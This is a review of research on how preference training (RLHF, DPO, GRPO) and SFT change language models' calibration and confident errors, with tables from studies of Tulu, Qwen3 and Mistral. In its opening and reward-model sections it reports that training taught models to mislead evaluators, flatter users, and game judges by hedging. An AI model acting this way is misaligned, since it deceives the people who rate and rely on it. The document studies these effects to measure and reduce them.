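In a control experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) replaced the usual training reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. The researchers infer that the usual reward had taught the model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. If raters respond so little to added correctness, another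 round of training on their preferences would do little to preserve it.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) bases a philosophical argument on this pattern but presents no new data. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. A model that promises a parcel in three to five business days without access to shipping records is a bullshitter in this sense. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces such behaviour by design, because it rewards the impression of reliability, and in this reward "truth carries no gradient".

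The strong claim that raters ignore factual errors conflicts with the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters marked such errors down slightly. The difference matters over many rounds of RLHF, because raters can reverse the advantage of sounding confident only if they mark false answers down.

### Reward models

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by changing only the stated confidence. They took RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a preferred ("chosen") and a rejected answer, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High confidence scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores ran from 0 to 3. A system prompt explained the scale to the reward model. In two of the tests, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. In another, the chosen answer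 had a low confidence score and the rejected one had a high score.

Leng and colleagues' main examples were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained model whose probabilities imply a reward. Both consistently favoured the high-confidence copy of an answer, whether the answer was a chosen or a rejected one. When the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen answer a low one, both models picked the rejected answer far more often than before. All the other reward models they tested had the same bias to varying degrees, and it became subtler without the system prompt.

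They report how many times each model preferred each copy, but the formula for repeated rounds requires the difference in scores. A reward model that scores the confident copy 0.05 higher and one that scores it 0.5 higher would both prefer it every time, but the second would shift the log-odds ten times as far in each round.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five reward models, most of them near the top of a current leaderboard, with confidence expressed in words instead of scores. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A sound reward model should prefer the hedged version when X is wrong, but all five significantly preferred the direct wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer cut the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one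 by an average of 22.6%. The paper also found that sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with the user, persists in current reward models.

The hedging bias was fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct ones, and removed activity along the resulting direction before computing the score. Each model then scored direct answers higher on questions where it already ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher on the rest. So the reward models already contained some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but their general bias against hedging had masked it. Sycophancy was harder to remove this way.

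Developers can also overcorrect a bias. An older reward model in the same study favoured long answers, as many early ones did. Several newer models, trained on data curated to prevent this, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. A preference for confident answers could similarly reverse between rounds if developers curated data against it.

At least one automated judge could reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions by comparing the claims in different captions, and it includes a safeguard against systematic hedging that games the judge. A judge that mainly counts false claims might well penalise vague captions only lightly. The safeguard deliberately gives confident captions a small advantage by multiplying the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a length-dependent allowance, so five extra hedges cut the reward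 to 61% of its original value.

### Training against the bias

Leng and colleagues built two remedies for PPO and one for DPO. One of the PPO remedies, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. This needs no answer key, but the reward model learns to match confidence to raters' preferences rather than to truth. If raters chose a fluent fabrication, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it.

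PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence score $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the answer alone, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains another point if the model claims full confidence and loses 0.6 if it claims 20%. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse. Because the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, the model does best by claiming 100% whenever it expects the answer to beat the average and 0% otherwise. This separates good answers from bad, but unlike the Brier-score reward of Damani and colleagues, the formula never makes 60% the best report for a model that is 60% confident.

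The study trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on six sets of questions. The figures below average the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy plus ECE equals its average stated confidence.

| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.95 |
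| Ordinary reward model, confidence prompts added | 54% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, with and without written reasoning), although they write that it worsened calibration. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, even though stated confidence probably rose by about a point. The SFT model's stated confidence was already close to 100%, so any gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between the two. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in some comparisons and fell in others, mostly by less than 0.02.

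The third row is the most informative about compounding. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could act on the scores directly. ECE rose even though accuracy improved. On two of the six datasets, accuracy and ECE added up to 1 and confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, as would happen if the model always gave a confidence of ten out of ten. A single training run had therefore brought ECE close to its ceiling on those datasets.

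The same bias moved Mistral-7B less, raising its sum only from about 0.95 to 0.97. Leng and colleagues set the KL penalty to 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for Llama3-8B. Under the formula, a given premium shifts the log-odds five times as far with the smaller penalty. But the two runs also used different reward models, and their learning rates differed by a factor of five, so the result is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

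CDPO, the DPO version, adds the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss. Starting from a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through DPO, it lowered average ECE from 0.40 to 0.26 on questions answered without written reasoning. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without the confidence terms, also lowered it, to 0.32. Further preference training therefore doesn't have to worsen calibration, even when nobody designs it to help. (This was more data for an existing model, not a new round, since the answers didn't come from that model.)

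The exception was SciQ, a set of science questions that the model answers correctly 89% of the time. CDPO had an ECE of 0.10 there, compared with 0.08 for the original DPO model and 0.01 for ordinary DPO on the extra pairs. CDPO may have lowered confidence too far on questions where high confidence was appropriate.

### Planting the bias on purpose

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) designed a reward that favoured confident wording. He used it to train Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more.

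That last bonus is ten times the premium in the worked example. With Sahoo's KL penalty of 0.1, it would raise the share of assertions from 50% to 99% in a single round if training reached the optimum. Yet on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE rose only from 0.097 in the untrained model to 0.103 after 750 training steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A comparison model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099.

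The effect may have been small for several reasons. In a check before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. If all four sampled answers to a prompt contradict the planted answer, they earn the same score for agreement, so that part of the reward gives GRPO no training signal. The test may also have missed an effect, because training rewarded agreement and wording, whereas Sahoo measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions without a planted answer. The model could have become much more assertive in its prose without those probabilities changing.

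Calibration error in the worst confidence group rose from 0.199 in the untrained model to 0.213 in the trivia model and 0.223 in the sycophantic one. Sahoo suggests that this points to "cumulative worst-case miscalibration with successive fine-tuning". But the sycophantic run started from the untrained model's weights, not the trivia model's, so the three measurements give no evidence about whether miscalibration accumulates.

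Because a planted bias has a known size, a longer experiment of this type could measure how much miscalibration a given bias towards confidence causes, and which signs of confidence it affects. It can't show that real raters favour confident answers, or how strongly, because the experimenter wrote the reward.

### When both answers already sound sure

Compounding depends on whether raters and reward models still favour confident answers once the policy has stopped hedging, and models released by 2023 had already mostly stopped. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that only 5% of answers to general-knowledge questions contained any expression of certainty or doubt, although an explicit request raised this to 65%. At 5%, two independent answers to the same question would differ in whether they contain such an expression at most 9.5% of the time, so raters would seldom be able to choose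 between them on tone.

The human ratings suggest that the advantage of sounding confident would shrink once answers no longer contain hedges. Hosking and colleagues found that instructing a model to be assertive raised the perceived quality of its answers only slightly above that of ordinary answers, while instructing it to be cautious produced the lowest-rated answers of all. So raters seem mainly to penalise doubt, and give little extra reward to an answer that already sounds sure.

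A reward model's preference for confidence may differ from its raters'. Leng and colleagues note that the usual preference datasets contain hardly any answers with explicit confidence scores, yet every reward model they tested preferred high scores. The bias must have come from something else, perhaps the general tone of the chosen answers or the underlying language model. This is a reason to doubt the earlier expectation that a reward model refitted on uniformly assertive answers would become nearly neutral about tone. It could keep a preference that its current data neither support nor contradict, and penalise any hedged answer the policy produces. Measuring the extra reward for confidence in each round would settle this.

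### Whether errors become harder to catch

Fresh feedback can correct confident errors only if raters notice them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) tested whether an answer's explanation helps a rater judge if the answer is right. The study followed two open model families, Tulu 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final release.

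The raters were language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhu and colleagues recorded whether a rater judged each answer correctly, first from the answer alone and then with the explanation. Their overall score gives equal weight to answers that were easy to judge without the explanation and those that were hard, and to right and wrong answers. The table shows that score for Tulu, separately for right and wrong answers.

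| Tulu 3.1 | Wrong answers caught: SFT | Wrong answers caught: DPO | Right answers accepted: SFT | Right answers accepted: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79% | 71% | 91% | 93% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 76% | 72% | 75% | 83% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59% | 57% | 65% | 73% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 70% | 66% | 61% | 70% |

After DPO, raters caught a smaller share of both Tulu's and OLMo 2's wrong answers on all four benchmarks. But they also accepted more of Tulu's right answers, so its explanations had become more convincing whether or not the answer was correct. Tulu's overall score fell only on GSM8K, from 0.854 to 0.823. This drop is small compared with the noise, since the final Tulu release scores 0.839 on GSM8K in one of the paper's tables and 0.788 in another at identical accuracy. The share of wrong answers caught fell in all eight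 comparisons, which is more persuasive than the size of any one change.

Some of the decline may also be because the remaining errors were probably on harder questions. On GSM8K, Tulu got 34% of answers wrong after SFT and 18% after DPO. If easy and hard errors were equally common, raters would have missed errors in about 7% of all answers after SFT and 5% after DPO. The next round of raters would then see fewer false answers but penalise a smaller share of them.

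Zhu and colleagues also compared models of different strength. Some GSM8K errors fooled the raters when they saw no explanation. Explanations exposed 47% to 60% of these errors for three small models, but only 7% to 22% for four much larger ones. The larger models made very few errors on this test, so their percentages rest on a handful of questions. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on MATH500, where it was right 90% of the time and its explanations exposed 78% of the errors that had fooled raters without them, a higher share than for any small model.

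People may not behave like these raters. In a check on 40 competition problems, 19 students judged 84% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. The language models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students judged answers from only one model at one stage of training, so their results don't show whether people also catch fewer errors after DPO.

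More hedging wouldn't necessarily help raters. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the answers a model was least confident in to express doubt, the overall score typically improved by less than 0.02. Rewording every answer this way worked at least as well, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. If hedges don't mark the errors, raters who start rewarding hedges will teach the next policy to sound less sure about everything.

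## Calibration measured along a single training pipeline

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how preference training affects calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with how often that option was right. The pre-trained model had an ECE of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training with PPO. OpenAI reported only these two stages, so the results don't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT. Later researchers have measured calibration at the stages in between using open models, or have trained such models further themselves.

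### Five models before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues, who argue that DPO margins grow without limit, also ran the largest of these comparisons. They put 22,267 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, testing both the base version of each, trained only to predict text, and the chat version its developer released. About 12,500 questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and the rest from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. The models always chose the most probable next token. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if it scored at least 0.95.

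Qwen3-8B, for example, named Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* with a score of 0.995. John le Carré wrote the book. Two annotators reviewed 500 confident errors to rule out spelling variants and the like, and confirmed that 493 were false.

The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the chat versions made 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. But the chat versions also gave many more confident answers that were right, so it helps to compare the share of each model's confident answers that were wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

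| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

By this measure the increase is 3- to 10-fold. If the score is treated as the probability that an answer is correct, a calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of answers scoring above 0.95. All five base models stay within that limit and all five chat versions exceed it. But a three-token answer can clear the 0.95 cut-off when the probability of the whole answer is only 0.86, and judged by that probability, the two chat versions with error rates near 10% might not be overconfident.

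Two sets of accuracy figures in the study can't both be right. In the main results, the chat version is less accurate than the base version in all five pairs, by 8 to 11 points, but in a breakdown by dataset it is more accurate for every model. Mistral-7B's accuracy, for example, falls from 52% to 42% in the main results but rises from 36% to 48% when calculated from the breakdown. The counts of confident errors also differ. For Qwen3-8B, they increase from 50 to 1,768 in one place (35-fold) and from 92 to 924 in the other (10-fold).

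The conflict affects how to interpret ECE, which rose in the main results from 0.02–0.10 in the base models to 0.26–0.40 in the chat versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE rose by 24 points while accuracy fell by 10, so about 40% of the rise could come from the model knowing less or answering worse rather than from greater confidence. If accuracy actually went up, it can't explain any of the rise. Confident errors increase at least tenfold in both sets of figures, so the increase seems real, but its exact size is not very reliable.

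### How much of it is the chat format?

Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the overconfidence by asking the chat versions the same questions without the markers that normally frame a user's message. This control matters for repeated training because the harm would be a one-off shift if the format produced most of the overconfidence.

| Model | Base | Chat version, with format | Chat version, without format | Part of the increase that disappears |
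|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changed weights, not the format, account for most of the increase in confident errors. Their counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and only narrowly. For the other two models, most of the additional confident errors disappear when the format is removed. The remaining count is still 4 to 14 times the base model's, so the weight changes matter there too.

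Some of the remaining gap may also come from a difference in the prompts. The published prompts include two worked examples before each question for the base models, but none for the chat versions without the format.

Agreement between samples moved in the same direction as token probability. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers with some randomness, Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer for 68% of its confident errors. This is expected, because near-certain token probabilities leave little room for samples to differ, but it means that asking again does not reveal these errors. They also scored an agreement-based measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer as more certain than a random wrong one. AUROC was 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on chat versions, close to the 0.50 expected from random ranking.

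Many of these errors seem to be fabrications rather than near misses. In Mistral-7B's confident errors on PopQA, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 42 among the model's candidates. In its confident errors on TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, the median rank was 6, which suggests the model had some knowledge of the answer but produced a different one.

### One stage at a time

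Some developers publish a model after every stage of post-training, so researchers can trace where the confident errors come from. Huang and colleagues followed Tulu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B, through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The first two columns below give percentages of all 22,267 questions, and the last is calculated from the number of errors at each stage.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
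|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.2% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

Confident errors rose from 63 to 852, a factor of 13.5, because the final model gave 4.2 times as many confident answers as the base model and the share of them that were wrong was 3.2 times as large. Someone who relies on the model's confident answers would notice only the higher error rate, since the increase in confident answers brought far more right answers than wrong ones.

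Measured this way, the harm grew by about 4 percentage points at SFT, 3.5 at DPO and 2 at RLVR. The increases also shrink in log-odds (0.70, 0.40 and 0.17), so the slowdown isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points.

This pattern does not establish that the process is levelling off, because the three stages used different methods, data and amounts of training, and there is no evidence that a second DPO stage would have added less than the first. The share of wrong answers among net additions to the confident group also rose, from about 11% at SFT to 17% at DPO and 24% at RLVR. Presumably a model first becomes confident on the questions it knows best, and further training makes it confident on questions it knows less well.

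DPO, the only one of these stages that used preference data, added 363 of the 789 extra confident errors, or 46%. SFT added 195 and RLVR 231, so more than half of the increase came from stages without preference data. This counts against attributing the increase entirely to raters' preference for confident answers.

The factor of 13.5 also depends on a very small starting count. Huang and colleagues report 63 confident errors for the Llama-3.1-8B base model in this comparison, but 38 in their main results and 23 in the breakdown by dataset. With 23, the factor would be 37. The changes from SFT onwards involve hundreds of errors and are easier to believe. The entropy over the first token of the model's answer, which is zero when the model is certain, also fell at every stage, from 3.63 to 2.82, 2.15 and 1.94.

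Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise on Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. Answer length explains most of the 50-fold jump at DPO. The base model answered in about three tokens, while the SFT model wrote sentences of 10 to 13 tokens on average. Ordinary words in a sentence have many possible substitutes, so their lower probabilities pull the geometric mean below the 0.95 cut-off even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability. At a cut-off of 0.80, the SFT model had 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341.

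To get around this, Huang and colleagues measured entropy on the first token alone, where Zephyr's fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But the first token is often a word like "The", so a model that had settled into one way of opening its answers would show lower entropy even if it had not become surer of any fact. Tulu is better evidence because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

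### Ten passes over the same preferences

Huang and colleagues also trained a model much longer than usual. They ran DPO on the chat version of Mistral-7B for ten epochs, using 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. A second run used a modified loss that caps the margin.

| Epoch | Accuracy, DPO | Confident errors, DPO | ECE, DPO | Confident errors, capped | ECE, capped |
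|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 | 1,612 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 | 1,610 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 1,559 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 1,480 | 0.363 |

With ordinary DPO, ECE rose by 0.128. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points over the same period, so more than a third of the rise could reflect lost knowledge rather than added confidence. Confident errors peaked at epoch 8 and then fell, but ECE kept rising. This can happen because ECE also includes overconfidence below 0.95, the threshold for counting an error as confident.

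The size of the rise is uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, one epoch of DPO on the same model and data gives an ECE of 0.378, up from 0.357 before training. If those figures are right, the other nine epochs added only about 0.03. Either way, the first epoch had little effect, as the model made 1,615 confident errors before it and 1,630 after. That change is much smaller than at Tulu's DPO stage, where confident errors more than doubled. Mistral's chat version had already been through its developer's post-training, and 3,000 pairs is a small dataset.

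A smaller experiment bears more directly on repeated rounds. Huang and colleagues ran single epochs with three values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 0.357 |
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 0.370 |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 0.377 |
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 0.389 |

In theory, four rounds with a KL coefficient of 0.20, a fixed reward and a reference reset each round would give the same result as one run at 0.05. ECE rose 2.5 times as much at 0.05 as at 0.20, while the formula predicts that the log-odds would move four times as far. The direction fits the theory, and one epoch on a small dataset probably stops well short of the optimum. But this extrapolates from one round and assumes that the next round's raters would judge exactly as the last ones did.

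The modified loss works by putting a ceiling on how much a preference pair can reward a wider margin $\Delta$:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M_{\max})\bigr),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}$$

Here $H$ is the reference model's entropy over the first token, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and the main runs set $M_0$ to 3.8 and $\gamma$ to 1. Once $\beta\Delta$ passes the ceiling, widening the margin no longer lowers the loss, so the pair no longer changes the model. The ceiling is lower where the reference model was less certain, but in practice this adjustment is slight. At the average entropy of Mistral's chat version, the ceiling is still about 3.5. In a test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling left 142, and an adjustable one left 138.

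The ceiling reduced confident errors by only 2.4% after one epoch, because most margins had not yet reached it, but by 35% at epoch 8. Accuracy never fell noticeably. ECE still climbed from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten epochs with accuracy unchanged, so average confidence must have risen by about eight points despite the ceiling.

It has a more basic limit as a remedy for miscalibration that compounds across rounds. The formula measures the margin from the reference model, so a pipeline that updates its reference every round would also reset each pair's allowance.

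### Three kinds of training on the same data

The Tulu stages differ in both method and data. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three separate runs, one each with SFT, DPO and GRPO, using the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. Each run lasted 1,600 steps.

For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model first answered and was then asked whether its answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

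The starting model was already overconfident after its developer's reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%.

| Qwen3-4B, average of seven benchmarks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
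|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' comparison, SFT did far better than GRPO and DPO. ECE fell in all three runs, and AUROC got worse only under DPO. These results are milder than their claim that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence.

They attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to better accuracy, which narrows the gap to a confidence that stays near 100%. This explanation fits the multiple-choice tasks but not TriviaQA without supporting documents, where accuracy moved by less than a percentage point in either run and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO. ECE fell there because mean confidence, calculated by averaging their figures for the ten confidence groups, dropped from 72% to 50% with GRPO and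 53% with DPO, close to the actual accuracy of 53% to 54%.

This is likely because the training data included the model's own right and wrong answers, along with the question of whether they were correct, so both methods taught it to answer "No" more often. But its confidence was extreme, averaging near 0 or near 1 in almost every group.

The DPO run is a poor proxy for training on human preferences. Xie and colleagues paired each correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one, and each correct mathematics or trivia solution with an empty string. No rater chose between the responses, so the pairs could not reflect a rater's preference for confident wording. The run tests the DPO loss on pairs whose labels never conflict, the case where the theory says the optimal margin is infinite.

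Xie and colleagues recommend SFT after reinforcement learning to repair calibration. Their evidence is their SFT run on Qwen3, which its developer had already trained with reinforcement learning. They did not try to repair their own GRPO or DPO models. For open questions, the SFT data came from the model's own correct solutions. Training on these raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original solutions cut it to 83.1%.

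The repaired confidence was useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do this only when its confidence was below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the starting model looked up rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its scores lay between those values. For the repaired model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so an operator could choose how cautious the model should be.

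The repair may not carry over to a pipeline with repeated rounds, for two reasons. All seven benchmarks appeared in the training data, along with the yes-or-no question that supplied the confidence scores, so the result may be specific to those tasks. Xie and colleagues also did not train the repaired model on preferences afterward. If the next round undoes the repair, developers would have to redo it every time. Otherwise, a short SFT stage between rounds would stop miscalibration from building up with little extra compute.

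### When further training left calibration alone

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, ran RLHF in its original form, with a reward model and PPO. (This is a different team from the one behind *Justified or Just Convincing?*.) They first instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and responses. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for the reward model by ranking responses from three models, including itself. They then ran PPO for three more epochs and measured token-probability ECE on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions.

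Instruction tuning worsened calibration, and in almost every setting more epochs worsened it further. RLHF did not significantly increase ECE, and ECE did not rise over the three epochs.

This is evidence against the idea that RLHF always harms calibration, but the training method may explain the result. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for RLHF, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their instruction-tuning experiments show that LoRA protects calibration. ECE became visibly worse from epoch to epoch with full training, but often changed by only about 0.001 with LoRA. They ran no RLHF without LoRA, so we can't tell whether RLHF itself did little harm or LoRA prevented the harm. If LoRA prevented it, developers have another low-compute way to limit the damage in each round.

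The tasks may also have been insensitive to changes in calibration, because a reward model that favours confident answers to instructions puts little direct pressure on how the language model completes a Wikipedia sentence.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) report a newer result of the same kind in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on common-sense multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a prompt is safe, with 500 examples for each task. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision, and tested each model on the dataset it had trained on and on an unfamiliar one.

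GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons, and SFT lowered it further in every one. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.30 at the start, 0.24 after GRPO and 0.07 after SFT. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the drop under GRPO to accuracy, which rose while nearly all the confidence scores stayed close to 1.

Their figures allow a rough check, since accuracy plus ECE again gives the average confidence of an overconfident model. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, that sum rose from 98.3% at the start to 99.3% after GRPO. This one-point rise removes more than half of the remaining distance to certainty, a shift of about 0.9 in log-odds. GRPO seems to have kept raising confidence in a range where the increase could hardly affect ECE.

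Yaldiz and colleagues trace the high scores to the model's written reasoning. The reasoning already contains an answer before the model states its decision, so the final token copies that answer and gets a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. As with the stated percentages that Wang and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning can't strengthen calibrated decisions if none appear in the samples. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the training to adjust the decision token's probability directly, which cut ECE by up to 9 points with about the same accuracy.

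### Why the results disagree

The starting model explains much of the difference between these results. Tulu's base model was confident about only 7% of the questions, and every later stage raised that figure. Damani et al. also began with a model trained only to predict text, and in their experiments ordinary RLVR raised average confidence on unfamiliar datasets from about 93% to nearly 100%. Xie et al. and Yaldiz et al. used Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Most of those models' confidence scores were already at the maximum, so any gain in accuracy improved calibration.

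The same push towards confidence can therefore raise ECE in one study and lower it in another. A developer who measured only the later part of a long pipeline might conclude that further training was harmless or even helpful, when calibration had already worsened before the first measurement.

The choice of measure matters as much. Xie and colleagues recorded lower confidence on trivia because they asked the model to judge its own answers, a task they had trained it on. The same model could well have given those answers higher token probabilities. The probability of a decision token after written reasoning mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning stated a conclusion. The geometric mean that Huang and colleagues used depends partly on the length of the answer. These scores can change independently, so a null result in one doesn't refute a rise in another.

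SFT worsened calibration for Huang and colleagues and for Zhu and colleagues but greatly improved it for the other two teams, who used a different kind of SFT. In the first two studies, the researchers trained the model to imitate conversational answers and then tested its confidence about facts. In the other two, they trained it to predict the correct labels and then measured the probabilities it gave those same labels. Training on labels rewards probabilities that match how often each label is right, whereas training on a fluent paragraph about an obscure painter rewards writing the paragraph, whether or not the model has any information about the painter.

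The remaining difference is the amount of training, which is hard to judge. One epoch of DPO on 3,000 pairs barely changed the number of confident errors, but eight epochs raised it by almost half. A study that stops training early may find no effect for that reason alone.

### Why none of this is a second round

Tulu 3 went through each training stage once, including a single round of preference training with DPO. The rise from 8.0% to 11.6% at that stage is therefore an estimate of the effect of one round of DPO on one model. RLVR then raised the figure again, but it checks answers against a key, so this second rise doesn't show what another round of preference training would have done.

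All ten epochs of the run used the same 3,000 pairs and the same reference model. By epoch 8 the model was making 48% more confident errors than after the first epoch, and no rater, human or AI, had judged any of them. New comparisons might have reduced those errors by penalizing them, or reinforced them if raters mistook the confident tone for knowledge. The run included no new comparisons, so its curve can't be used to forecast the effect of eight rounds of RLHF.

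Reinforcement learning steps come somewhat closer to a round of RLHF, since PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers from the changing model. However, the source of reward stays fixed. In the GRPO runs, it was an answer key, so an answer's tone could not affect its score. In the RLHF run of Zhu and colleagues, it was a reward model fitted once to responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, none of which came from the model in training. Three epochs of PPO could exploit that reward model's errors further, but could not correct them or add new ones.

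## Experiments that repeat the whole loop

No published study appears to have measured calibration after each of several RLHF rounds in which people judged new answers. The closest experiments either repeat the full cycle but measure only reward, or train repeatedly on labels from an answer key or an AI judge. A few other studies report ECE after each round, but their rounds only prompt the model and don't change its weights.

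### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the most complete version of the loop. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a simulated rater chose one answer from each pair. They then trained a new reward model on these choices and used its scores to train a policy. The simulated rater, which they call the gold model, was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The researchers ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

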